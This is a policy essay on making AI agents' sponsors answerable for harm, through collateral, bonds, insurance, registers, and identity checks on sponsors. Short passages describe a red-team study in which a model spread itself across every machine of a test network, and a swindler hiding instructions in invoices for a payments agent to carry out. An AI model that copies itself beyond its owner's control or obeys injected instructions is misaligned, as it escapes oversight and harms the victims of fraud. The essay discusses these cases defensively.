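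Collateral could cover the vaccines, but it ties up money. Even a rich sponsor that could earn 6% elsewhere would give up $75,000 a year by posting $1.25 million. If it installed the thermostats, the same sponsor could insure the full $5 million for much less than that. Insurance is therefore usually cheaper for rare, large losses, if an insurer will sell it.

An agent could in principle post collateral itself. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen consider this for agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution. Broughel, discussing the essay, says this can happen by accident, for instance if an agent's creator dies or its nominal owner is a shell company. Pearson and Cowen argue that losing money will deter an agent only if it has a lasting identity, cares a lot about money and faces a legal system that can take its money away.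 Even a human sponsor lacks a lasting identity in this sense if they can close one company and open another. But collateral pays victims whether or not it deters anybody, so a shop could reasonably accept it from an agent with no sponsor for purchases up to the sum posted.

### Werbach's three-tier register

The register that Werbach proposes in *Agents, Inc* ties the money behind an agent to its level of registration:

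- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration also records attributes such as the agent's function, its responsible deployer, what data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer gets some legal protection.
- Full registration adds a surety bond and a contract for settling disputes.

The bond would work through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met. The dispute terms would be in a Ricardian contract, which people can read as a legal document and software can read as data.

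Werbach takes the legal protection from company law, with limited liability as the reward for registering and the threat of courts lifting it as the sanction. The refrigeration firm would gain little from this, since it has only $200,000 to protect. A company worth $20 million would gain much more, because it could use limited liability to reduce what it stands to lose from its agent. Limited liability without a bond could therefore create the judgment-proof problem in a company that didn't have it before. Giving substantial protection only to sponsors in the top tier would be safer. The adequate-capital condition in Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies has a similar purpose.

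A smart contract can easily check whether a payment arrived by Friday, but not whether a vaccine shipment spoiled because of the agent or because a driver left a door open. Somebody would have to decide that and enter the decision into the contract. If the contract has to hold the whole sum in advance, the bond is really collateral and ties up just as much money.

Blycha and colleagues point out that Werbach's scheme responds only after an agent has departed from its registered function, whereas their own architecture would block an unauthorised act. But the refrigeration agent is authorised to set temperatures and may set the wrong one, so its sponsor needs money available to cover the damage even if every permission check works.

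Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need, creating a market that sustains itself without government mandates. That seems plausible where the people at risk can insist on insurance. The warehouses can require the refrigeration firm to buy it before they hire the firm, but a vaccine maker that stores goods in one of them may not know that an agent sets the temperature, so it may not think to ask for insurance.

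### The Agentic Risk Standard in simulation

Hua and colleagues combine all these instruments except the surety bond in their Agentic Risk Standard. Two of them work at t54.ai, whose developers publish the standard's software. In their example, Andy, a customer, wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee goes into escrow. An underwriter offers to cover the loss of Andy's $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the agent's provider posts $1 of collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays Andy, and the provider may lose its $1. If the provider won't post collateral, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk.

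Hua and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 5,000 jobs. Each job went like this:

1. The simulation drew a sum of money at risk, typically around $55, and a chance that the agent would lose all of it, which averaged 15%.
2. The underwriter estimated the risk and set the collateral, which rose steeply as the risk increased. It set a premium to cover the rest of the expected loss, sometimes with a markup.
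3. The customer made a rough estimate from 100 past jobs, and chose cover if the expected loss was greater than the premium.
4. The provider decided whether to post the collateral. The chance that it would was 90% for a tiny deposit and fell to 10% for a deposit equal to the whole sum.
5. If the provider refused, the customer cancelled half the time and otherwise went ahead without cover.

When the underwriter's estimates were perfect and it charged no markup, 44.6% of customers chose cover, and customers' average losses fell by 61%. When it doubled the premium, 12.6% chose cover and losses fell by 24%. Across these runs, requiring collateral prevented roughly 15–20% of failures, because some providers refused to post it and their customers cancelled.

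The headline figures overstate the scheme's benefit to customers because they leave out the premiums. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure, the provider posts about $38 under one of the collateral formulas that Hua and colleagues tried (midpoint 20%, steepness 10). The premium without a markup is $9.34. In the simulation's accounts, a covered customer's expected loss falls from $15 to zero, but after paying the premium the customer is only $5.66 better off. That $5.66 comes from the collateral the provider can expect to forfeit. With a 50% markup, the premium rises to $14.01 and the customer gains only $0.99.

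Requiring collateral also blocks jobs that would have succeeded. On the same job, the provider would refuse to post collateral about 40% of the time, so about 20 jobs in 100 would never happen. Three of those would have failed, and the other 17 would have gone well.

In the simulation, customers' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter failed to detect nearly all the risk and sold cover far too cheaply. In the most extreme case, it finished with a deficit of 67,483. A real underwriter would have gone bankrupt long before that and stopped paying claims, but the simulated one kept paying. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that an underwriter who underestimates risk becomes insolvent, and say the simulation isn't calibrated to real failure rates.

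More importantly for the refrigeration firm, providers in the simulation can't make their agents safer. Each has a fixed failure rate and chooses only whether to post collateral. The simulation can therefore show how cover might spread losses and prevent some risky jobs, but not whether it would lead anyone to add a safety measure such as a thermostat.

### Which agents count as risky

Requiring insurance for every agent would be excessive, because most of them could do little harm. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, combines mandatory insurance with four tiers of risk. Agents in the top tier, which includes warfare agents, would be illegal. Agents for medical diagnosis and financial management are classed as high risk, customer service agents as moderate risk, and personal assistants as minimal risk.

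These tiers depend mainly on an agent's purpose, which can be a poor guide to what it can do. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own machine. It can read email and manage calendars, but also deploy code and run commands directly on the computer. If a freelancer uses this personal assistant at work, it could delete a client's database.

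Classifying agents by their permissions makes more sense. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to reverse. The safe end includes reading records and drafting text, and the risky end includes moving funds, filing reports with regulators, changing access rights or infrastructure, and creating further agents. Judging by actions alone, they consider an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read.

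Building on this, a law could require cover for any agent whose permissions allow it to do at least one of these things:

1. run up debts above a set sum before a person reviews them;
2. change systems that strangers depend on, such as a hospital's records or a warehouse's refrigeration;
3. start copies of itself on machines that its owner doesn't control;
4. cause serious harm to others that nobody can reverse.

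The first test refers to debts because an agent that overspends mostly loses its owner's money. The freight company's payments agent can pay out €250,000 a week, but the company already has a strong incentive to prevent mistakes with its own cash. Outsiders are at risk from what the agent can buy on credit, such as €30,000 of tyres.

The test about copying is the hardest to match with a sum of money. Blycha and colleagues report an October 2026 study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a test network in four trials out of five. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how far such an agent would get on a well-defended network. But if an agent did copy itself, a bond that was adequate for one agent might have to cover hundreds, and the sponsor could no longer switch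 them off. It would be better to withhold permission to copy than to set a bond for it.

Ana's shopping agent meets none of these tests, since she has capped its spending and shops take back boots. The customs ministry's agent meets the last one, because it can hold a container until the fruit inside rots. But a ministry can normally pay for spoiled fruit. An importer's obstacle to compensation is the law on claims against the state, which insurance wouldn't change.

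Sponsors would have an incentive to avoid the requirement by adding a human who approves everything. Hsu and colleagues would check for this in the approval logs. If reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes, the agent counts as supervised. If they approve by reflex, it counts as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. A freight company whose clerk approves 400 invoices in 20 minutes should therefore still have to buy a policy. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting a wrong proposal to see whether the reviewer catches it.

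### How large the sum should be

In the refrigeration example, a stake of $1.25 million is enough to make a $10,000 safeguard worthwhile for the firm. If the only effective safeguard cost $30,000, it would still be worth buying because it would prevent $40,000 of expected damage, but the firm would need $3.75 million at stake. In general, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the whole loss multiplied by the reduction in the chance of harm. The sponsor instead multiplies that reduction by its own stake. The two calculations agree for every precaution only when the stake equals the whole loss, here $5 million, which is also the sum needed to pay the victims in full.

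US law already sets minimum sums for some businesses that can do more damage than they could pay for.

| Business | Minimum cover | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate haulier carrying ordinary freight in heavy lorries | $750,000 | Liability insurance |
| Haulier carrying the most dangerous materials | $5 million | Liability insurance |
| Freight broker | $75,000 | Surety bond or trust fund |
| Large nuclear power plant | $500 million per site, plus up to about $158 million per reactor for an accident at any plant | Liability insurance, then a levy on the whole industry |

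The hauliers' minimum depends on the cargo, just as an agent's could depend on its permissions. But the $750,000 figure took full effect in 1985, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since then. A legislature that set a minimum for agents should link it to prices or require a regular review.

A freight broker finds hauliers for people with goods to move, and any hauliers it doesn't pay share a single $75,000 bond. If a broker collapses owing them $300,000, the bond covers at most 25 cents on the dollar. Agents would make this worse because they work quickly. A swindler's agent with a €75,000 bond could order €30,000 of tyres from each of ten dealers in one afternoon, and every dealer would see a genuine bond more than large enough to cover its own order. To prevent this, the surety or registrar would have to reserve part of the bond for each order and show dealers only what was left.

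US nuclear insurance is the best model for losses that no single sponsor could insure. If damage exceeds the $500 million that the plant's own insurance pays, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which makes roughly $15 billion available. This gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Because the money is collected only after an accident, the operators have to be solvent at that point. The arrangement works for a few dozen large, closely regulated sites and might work for the handful of companies that supply AI models, but it would not work for the thousands of two-person firms that use those models.

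### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

In 2026 many businesses probably had some insurance for their agents without knowing it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that most of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent": it falls under older cyber, professional or general liability policies that never mention AI. The insurer hasn't charged for this risk, and the customer may have to go to court to find out whether the policy covers it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in selling policies that name AI, but his co-authors include people from established insurers such as QBE and Generali.

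Insurers have begun to remove silent cover, where a policy covers AI risks only because it doesn't exclude them. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content, so the exclusions apply equally to a chatbot that drafts menus and an agent that controls refrigeration.

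A few specialists sell explicit cover, either as an addition to a cyber policy, often with a lower limit, or as a separate policy with a limit of up to $50 million. The $50 million limit would be ample for the refrigeration firm, if an insurer would cover the firm. But Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. The separate policies mostly cover risks such as invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to reputation. A sponsor would have to check whether its policy also covered a warehouse of spoiled vaccines.

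Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask who manages the agents, what those people know and whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out. They also cite a "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of these three things:

- read material from untrusted sources;
- see private data;
- communicate with outsiders or make important changes.

The freight company's payments agent does all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, sees the company's accounts and sends money. A swindler could hide instructions in an invoice and have the agent carry them out. The company could instead split the job between two agents. One would read invoices and fill in a form with a supplier number and an amount, and the other would pay from the form without ever seeing an invoice. An insurer that gave a discount for this would be acting like the refrigeration firm's insurer when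 it inspects the thermostats.

Compulsory cover for agents is still mostly an academic proposal. The *AI AGENT Act* (Warner, 2026), a June discussion draft of Senator Mark Warner's bill on registering providers, mainly aims to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would require platforms to let authorised agents use them on the same terms as human users. If it passed, agents would reach many more shops, which would increase the need for cover.

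In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill on liability for catastrophes, such as accidents that kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. It would make the developers of the most powerful models liable, but not the businesses and individuals who use them. The bill wouldn't require the refrigeration firm to carry insurance, and the firm's $5 million accident would be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

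Customers and suppliers can require insurance even when no law does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their cover, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Hosting firms and payment networks could similarly refuse to serve uninsured agents, including those whose sponsors had ignored a registration law.

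### Pricing cover without a loss history

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any for agents. To be 95% confident that the thermostats had cut the yearly risk of a loss to 0.2%, an insurer would need to see about 1,500 years of operation without one. If it insured 100 similar firms, that would take 15 years, and by then the agents would run on quite different models. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, and conclude that statistics on past claims will always lag behind.

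They recommend testing the agents instead. An insurer can run an agent through realistic tasks, pay people to attack it, or deliberately break one part of a system to see whether the fault spreads. It can repeat the tests every few months and adjust the premium. Insurers did something like this when electricity was new, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with its hazards.

An insurer could simulate 1,500 years of refrigeration in a few days, but the result would depend on whether the simulation included the faults that occur in real warehouses. Attackers would also look for whatever the tests had missed. Early policies will therefore have low coverage limits and premiums that include a large margin for error. If a government required $5 million of cover before anyone would sell it, it would effectively ban those agents. It could start with an amount that insurers already offer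 and raise it as they learn more about the risks.

### Many agents failing at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the refrigeration firm, all without thermostats and all with the same 1% risk. It should expect about ten claims a year, costing $50 million. If the failures are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will occur less than once in 500 years, so premiums of $65,000 a firm and a moderate reserve would keep the insurer solvent.

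But the firms' agents may share a model. Trout and colleagues cite figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through an API. If 300 of the firms use the same model and a faulty update makes all their agents misread temperatures on the same night, the insurer would owe $1.5 billion, about 23 years of premiums. It would go bankrupt, and most victims would get very little.

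For now, Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses caused by failures at the model provider. This protects the insurer, but the refrigeration firm would have a valid policy that paid nothing after the accident most likely to hurt many people at once. They also admit that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's own settings caused a loss, so the exclusion would lead to many lawsuits.

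A government that makes insurance compulsory shouldn't let insurers exclude model failures unless someone else covers them. Model providers are the obvious candidates because they can test an update before releasing it and are few enough for a levy like the nuclear industry's. For still larger disasters, Trout and colleagues consider a mutual insurer owned by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government backing.

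### Deliberate harm

Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose, because otherwise a swindler could insure a fraud. But the exclusion also means the policy won't pay the victim of a deliberate fraud, who is just as badly off as the victim of an honest mistake.

It is also unclear whose intent would count when an agent causes harm. An insurer might cite the presumption of intent in Delaware's draft law to refuse to pay for ordinary errors. A policy for agents should therefore specify that only the intent of the sponsor and its staff counts.

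A surety bond handles fraud better because the surety makes its promise to the victim. It can pay the dealer and then pursue the swindler for the money. US hauliers' insurance works partly this way. Their policies must include a clause called MCS-90, which requires the insurer to pay members of the public for the haulier's negligence even in some cases that the policy excludes. The haulier must then repay the insurer. A similar clause would suit compulsory insurance for agents, perhaps extended to fraud up to a modest sum.

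### Small sponsors

If the refrigeration firm installs the thermostats and the insurer adds a 30% margin, the firm would pay about $23,000 a year for safety equipment and cover. If its agent earns less than that, the firm will have to stop using it. Such an agent was profitable only because other people bore its risks, so this isn't a defect in the scheme.

A small sponsor with a safe agent has a better complaint. If a proper inspection costs $6,000, an insurer can cover it from a $200,000 premium but not from a $3,000 one. The insurer may therefore skip the inspection and charge small customers as though they were all careless, or turn them away.

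A group policy would help. If a software house runs agents for 50 small firms on one platform, an insurer can inspect the platform once and cover all 50. Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for banks that build many agents on a shared platform. The platform is assessed separately for what no agent on it can do, and each agent's assessment refers to that one. If the platform turns out to break its limits, all the assessments that rely on it become void. The insurer of a group policy would likewise have to treat the 50 firms as partly a single risk, because one platform failure could affect them all.

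### Cover that lapses unseen

An insurance certificate shows that a policy existed on the day the insurer issued the certificate. The sponsor might stop paying the premium a week later but keep showing the certificate to customers. A US haulier's insurer must normally give the federal regulator 30 days' notice before cancelling required cover. A register of agents could use the same rule and show each sponsor's cover as current, due to end on a given date, or ended. The dealer's software would check that status along with the agent's credential.

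A thirty-day notice period is long for an agent that can place thousands of orders a day. The insurer should remain liable throughout it, and the registrar could lower the agent's spending limit as soon as it receives the notice.

Damage can also come to light after the cover ends. Many professional and cyber policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If the payments agent leaks a supplier's bank details in March, the policy ends in June and the supplier discovers the leak in September, the insurer may owe nothing. Compulsory cover would have to include claims made for some years after the agent stops working, because otherwise a sponsor could switch off an agent and cancel the policy before the victims found out.

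## What evidence makes an attestation credible

When the tyre dealer accepts a register entry, a board resolution or an insurance status, it relies on a check that somebody else made, perhaps months earlier. The dealer can't repeat the check, but it can ask six questions about it:

1. How often do false sponsors pass?
2. What does a false attestation cost to obtain?
3. How old is the check?
4. How fast does revocation take effect?
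5. Who audits the registrar?
6. Who pays when the registrar is wrong?

A bank or marketplace would probably ask each registrar these questions once a year and have its software apply the answers to individual orders. The first question is the hardest to answer because a registrar knows how many false sponsors it caught but not how many it missed.

### How many false sponsors get through

Suppose a registrar receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are false, and its check catches 90% of the false ones. If it accepts all the honest applicants, the register will include ten false sponsors. That reduces the false share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 1,000 registered sponsors, which is low enough for a shop selling €90 boots.

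A rejected swindler can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, a swindler who tries up to seven times has a 52% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁷). If 100 swindlers do this, about 52 end up on the register, yet the registrar could still truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of false applications.

The attempts won't be fully independent. A crude forgery that fails once will probably fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each rejection will do better than the formula predicts. The registrar can't just ban second attempts, because honest people fail too. If it wrongly rejects 2% of them, 198 honest applicants need another chance, more than twice the number of swindlers it turned away. It could make each attempt stricter than the last and require an in-person visit for the third. Registrars would also have to tell one another about rejections, since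 one attempt at each of seven registrars gives the swindler the same 52% chance.

The result is much worse if one verification covers unlimited agents. Suppose each honest sponsor runs two agents and each false one starts 1,000. The ten false sponsors then have 10,000 agents and the 9,900 honest ones have 19,800, so a third of all agents have a false sponsor. With 52 false sponsors, the share is 72%. He et al. acknowledge this weakness in China's once-per-person check. Shops deal with agents, so a registrar should report its error rate per agent as well as per sponsor.

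If each attempt costs €200 in fees and forged papers and one in ten succeeds, a false registration costs €2,000 on average. If the forger uses that registration for 1,000 agents, the cost is €2 per agent, far less than the price of a security key.

### Global Shell Games

Registrars of AI agents are too new to have a track record, but researchers have tested a similar check on shell companies, which have no real business. International rules require that every company be traceable to the person who really controls it. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies for customers. In 2010–11, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether those firms followed the rules, as they describe in *Global Shell Games*.

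The researchers invented 21 consultants and made 7,466 approaches by email to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep things confidential, and asked for the price and which identity documents the firm needed. The rest of the email varied at random. Some consultants came from countries with a lot of corruption and said they worked in government procurement. Others had possible links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, sometimes with the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

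In 48% of their replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any. One firm offered to set up a company anonymously for an extra $25. Mentioning the rules and penalties made no difference, but firms asked for certified documents far less often when offered a premium. Firms replied less often to the apparently corrupt officials, but those that did were less likely to ask for certified identification. They were warier of possible terrorists and offered them anonymous companies less often.

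On average, a customer had to approach more than 25 firms in a tax haven to get an offer of an untraceable company, but only about ten in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Firms in the United States were especially lax. Their 660 replies included 274 offers that required no identification and only 62 that required some, and the rest were refusals.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020–21.

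| What the firm did | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Countries tightened their rules between the two rounds, but it took about ten approaches to get an offer of an untraceable company in the second round, compared with 11 in the first. The rounds used different lists of firms, so the small change may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement. Both rounds counted offers, not completed sales, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

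Most firms ignored the emails, but a swindler can easily send more. At the first round's offer rate of 8.7%, seven emails give a 47% chance of at least one offer, and 25 give about 90%. A swindler could approach many registrars in the same way to find a careless one.

Findley and colleagues also scored each country's written regulations and compared the scores with how its firms behaved in the first round. The regulations accounted for about 17% of the variation in behavior. The researchers call this a relatively strong relationship, but most of the variation remains unexplained, so a bank that judged a registrar by its written rules would often be wrong.

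### Companies House after a year of checks

For years, the UK's company register, Companies House, accepted directors' names without checking their identities, including Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they can form a company, and existing directors had to do so over the following year.

Around 90% of live companies had complied with the UK's identity verification rules by the rules' first anniversary, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, corrected over 75,000 pieces of personal data and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. Many people waited to verify their identity, and only 55% of directors and 42% of controlling owners had done so by the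 end of June, according to official figures cited in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026).

An appointment is a single company role, and one person can hold several. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that each person gets one personal code after a successful check and uses it for every role. Twelve million verified appointments therefore represent fewer than 12 million checks, and one mistaken check can put a false director on many boards.

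These figures count the people who completed the check but don't show how many of them used false identities. In the same announcement, Companies House says that 86% of customers surveyed found the process straightforward. It would also be useful to know how hard it is to pass the check with a forged identity.

Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* uses overdue filings as indirect evidence of directors who don't exist. A company can't file its annual confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, so a company with a director who doesn't exist should be late. Shareflo found 52,397 private companies that were well overdue on 1 September 2026 but hadn't been a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had filed. All the directors of another 5,321 had verified elsewhere. The remaining 33,675 had at least one director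 who showed no sign of having verified.

That is about 1% of the companies Shareflo examined. Some of these directors are probably fictitious, but others may have died, moved abroad or given up on the business. Shareflo, which sells compliance software, says its research doesn't establish that any particular company is fraudulent.

The checks also have gaps. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) points out that in June the government still had no timetable for covering limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies. Checks on the people who file documents won't start before November 2027, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification*.

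Enforcement has been slow relative to the scale of the problem. Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, according to figures obtained by Spotlight on Corruption. *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (Young, 2026) reports that the first prosecutions came in September and ended in fines for three directors. On 11 November, 11.4% of companies had yet to comply. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) describes them as "on a route towards compliance or enforcement", which could mean anything from a reminder to a court summons.

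### The United States stops asking

The United States has gone in the opposite direction. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required tens of millions of companies to tell the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, who owned or controlled them. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted American companies, and a final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete what US citizens and residents have already reported. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and only about their non-US owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

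The database was never open to the public, so the tyre dealer couldn't have used it. But a registrar verifying an American company might have asked for a copy of its report, and police could have used the database to trace the owner after a fraud. A registrar that accepts American companies now has to find out for itself who owns them. Arbel and colleagues cite this reporting law as a parallel to tying agents to people. The law's fate suggests that a register of agents' owners could also disappear within a few years.

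### Deepfakes and remote checks

Many registrars will check faces over the internet, because bringing every finance director to an office is expensive. A remote check usually compares the photograph in an identity document with live video and looks for signs of a living person. An attacker can present a mask or a screen to the camera (a presentation attack) or use software to feed a generated face directly into the video stream (an injection attack). Injection worries registrars more because an attacker who gets it to work once can repeat it under many names.

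Having an employee on the call offers limited protection against impostors. In early 2024 a worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues. A signed challenge, as in GLEIF's video sessions, wouldn't solve this problem for a new applicant, because it shows that the caller has a certain key but not that the face is real.

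A company that sells identity checks can count only the deepfake attacks it catches, so a rise in that count doesn't show whether its checks are getting safer. If it caught 900 attacks last year and 1,800 this year, the number of attempts may have doubled while its detection rate stayed the same. Or there may have been 2,000 attempts in both years while its detection rate improved from 45% to 90%.

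Relying parties should ask for results from a laboratory that tests the system with known attacks. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, uses two error rates: the share of attacks that the system accepts as real people, and the share of real people that it rejects as attacks. A registrar should publish both rates and the date of the test, because a system that stopped every fake face in 2024 may do badly against the generators of late 2026. The system also needs a test for injection attacks, which the standard doesn't cover.

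### Straw sponsors

Better checks on documents and faces won't stop a straw sponsor, who is a real person with genuine documents. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes a British woman, Donna, who advertised on Facebook that people could earn £450 a time, up to four times, for unspecified work. Dozens responded. The work was to become the director of a new company and falsely declare that they controlled it.

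The companies were part of a tax fraud that Donna and her recruits probably knew nothing about. The tax authority had limited certain incentives to companies with UK directors, so the organisers hired British people to start the companies. A few months later, the organisers typically replaced them with directors in the Philippines, who cost less and were harder to find.

The same method would work for agents. Suppose a swindler pays a student £450 to form a company, pass the face check and set up a security key, then takes the key away. The company's agent orders €30,000 of tyres on credit. The signature is valid, the board resolution covers the order, and the register correctly names the student as the only director. The dealer sues the company and wins, but the company has no assets and its director has an overdraft. The student may have committed an offence, but prosecuting her won't pay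 for the tyres or identify the swindler.

He and colleagues write that every system of real-name registration has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect China's agent system to do so too. Some people will sell their accounts for money, some will hand them over under threat, and others won't know that somebody has stolen their identity. A trace would correctly identify the registered person, but the police would then need ordinary detective work to find whoever was behind them.

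Identity checks may increase the number of straws, real people who front for someone else. Tax Policy Associates predicted in February 2025 that fraudsters would hire more real people once Companies House made it harder to use invented ones. The compliance figures can't test this, because every straw who passes the check counts as a success.

### Making straws harder to use

A cap on agents per person makes straws expensive for anyone who needs a lot of agents. If one straw costs £450 and can register 1,000 agents, each agent costs 45p. With a cap of 20, the swindler needs 50 straws to register the same number, which costs £22,500. The freight company with 200 agents could get a higher limit after a visit from the registrar. Competing registrars would have to recognise the same person under a shared pseudonym, which reduces privacy somewhat. A cap does nothing about the tyre order, which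 needs only one agent.

Repeat checks work best against accounts that their owners have sold. If a registrar rechecks a random tenth of its sponsors each month, a sold account has only a 28% chance of going a year without a check. The seller might agree to another face scan, but would probably want more money. The registrar should also check whenever control of a company changes, which is when Donna's companies became harder to trace. And it should recheck the agent's configuration, which Otsuka and colleagues note can change after enrolment.

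Personal liability deters only people who expect to face it. Companies House can fine people up to £2,000, so someone who is offered £450 to act as a straw and cares only about money would need to expect at least a 22.5% chance of the maximum fine before refusing. Prosecution could cost them more. The first three prosecutions are weak evidence of the risk to straws, because they were for failing to verify their identity, and a competent straw does verify.

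Foreign straw directors are even harder to deter. Using another researcher's measure of suspicious companies, Tax Policy Associates (2025) estimated that companies with only foreign directors were over six times more likely to be fraudulent than companies with at least one British director. A possible remedy is to make foreign directors appoint a UK agent who is subject to money-laundering rules. This would give the authorities someone they could pursue in the UK, provided the agent was not also a straw.

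Tax Policy Associates also suggests making new directors type out a warning that they could go to prison for fronting a company. The firms in the shell-company experiment ignored similar warnings, but they were professionals who presumably knew the rules. Donna's recruits may not have known them, so the warning is worth trying. In the same article, Tax Policy Associates calls for well-publicised prosecutions of people like Donna. One reader objected that someone they knew with a learning disability was probably being exploited in this way. Prosecutors should concentrate on recruiters and repeat offenders.

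Registrars can also look for unusual patterns. Donna's record would have stood out because she joined companies in batches, left within months and was replaced by directors on the other side of the world. But commercial software could match her with certainty to only nine posts and listed 14 more as possible, because the register often shows one person as several. The new personal codes should make such matches easier. Companies House also joined the National Fraud Database in September (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database*), which should help it connect new directors with frauds recorded elsewhere.

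Pattern detection produces many false alarms. Suppose ten of a registrar's 10,000 sponsors are straws, and its software flags 80% of the straws and 1% of everybody else. It flags eight straws and about 100 honest people. That would justify calling all of them, but not freezing their agents. The registrar has to look for suspicious patterns itself when shops can't see who owns an agent. In one such system, a platform can't ban a person, who can come back with a new agent.

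Caps and pattern detection together look like the best defence against mass fraud. None of these remedies is strong enough for a single large order, so the dealer should want money held in escrow.

### How old the answer is

When a problem arises, a relying party may keep accepting the attestation until somebody tells the registrar, the registrar updates its records, and the relying party checks them again. If the freight company takes three days to report that it has dismissed its finance director, updating the registrar's records every minute does little to shorten the delay. Relying parties should therefore ask how long the whole process has taken in real cases, as well as how long the registrar takes to process a report.

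Under Companies House rules, new owners of a company have 14 days to verify their identity, so the first delay can legally last that long. This is reasonable for a person, who may need time to find a passport, but an agent could order many tyres in that time. The dealer could treat any company that has changed hands in the past month as new and refuse it credit.

The damage also depends on how fast the agent can spend. The freight company's payments agent has a limit of €250,000 a week, which averages about €1,500 an hour, but a hijacker would spend the whole amount in the first few minutes. Fast revocation is therefore of little use without an hourly limit. With a limit of €5,000 an hour, a two-hour delay in revocation costs at most about €10,000.

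### Who audits the registrar and who pays

Applicants usually pay the registrar that checks them, which can weaken the checks. In the shell-company experiment, firms asked for fewer certified documents when the customer offered more money. Registrars should charge the same fee whether or not they accept the applicant, and someone other than the registrar should choose its auditor. The auditor should examine a random sample of files and telephone some of the sponsors, because a procedures manual doesn't show how carefully the staff follow it.

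Liability gives the registrar a reason to improve its checks without waiting for an audit. Suppose a better check costs €15 more per application, or €150,000 for 10,000 applications, and reduces the number of false sponsors who pass from ten to two. If each false sponsor costs victims €30,000, the better check prevents €240,000 in losses. A registrar that had to compensate the victims would gain €90,000 by adopting it, while one that pays nothing for its mistakes would lose €150,000.

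A registrar that accepts liability would have good reason to cap the number of agents per sponsor, since one mistake could otherwise lead to 1,000 claims. It would need to limit its liability and would probably need insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect the registrar. A registrar that accepts no liability may still be useful for small orders, such as one for €90, but its customers should know that they bear the risk.

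### What to ask of each owner

The evidence should depend on what the relying party could lose. These are suggestions for the three owners.

| Owner and request | Identity and authority | Freshness | If the attestation is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, low risk: boots for €90 | A registered key and a valid card; no name | Key status less than a day old | The shop or card issuer bears the loss |
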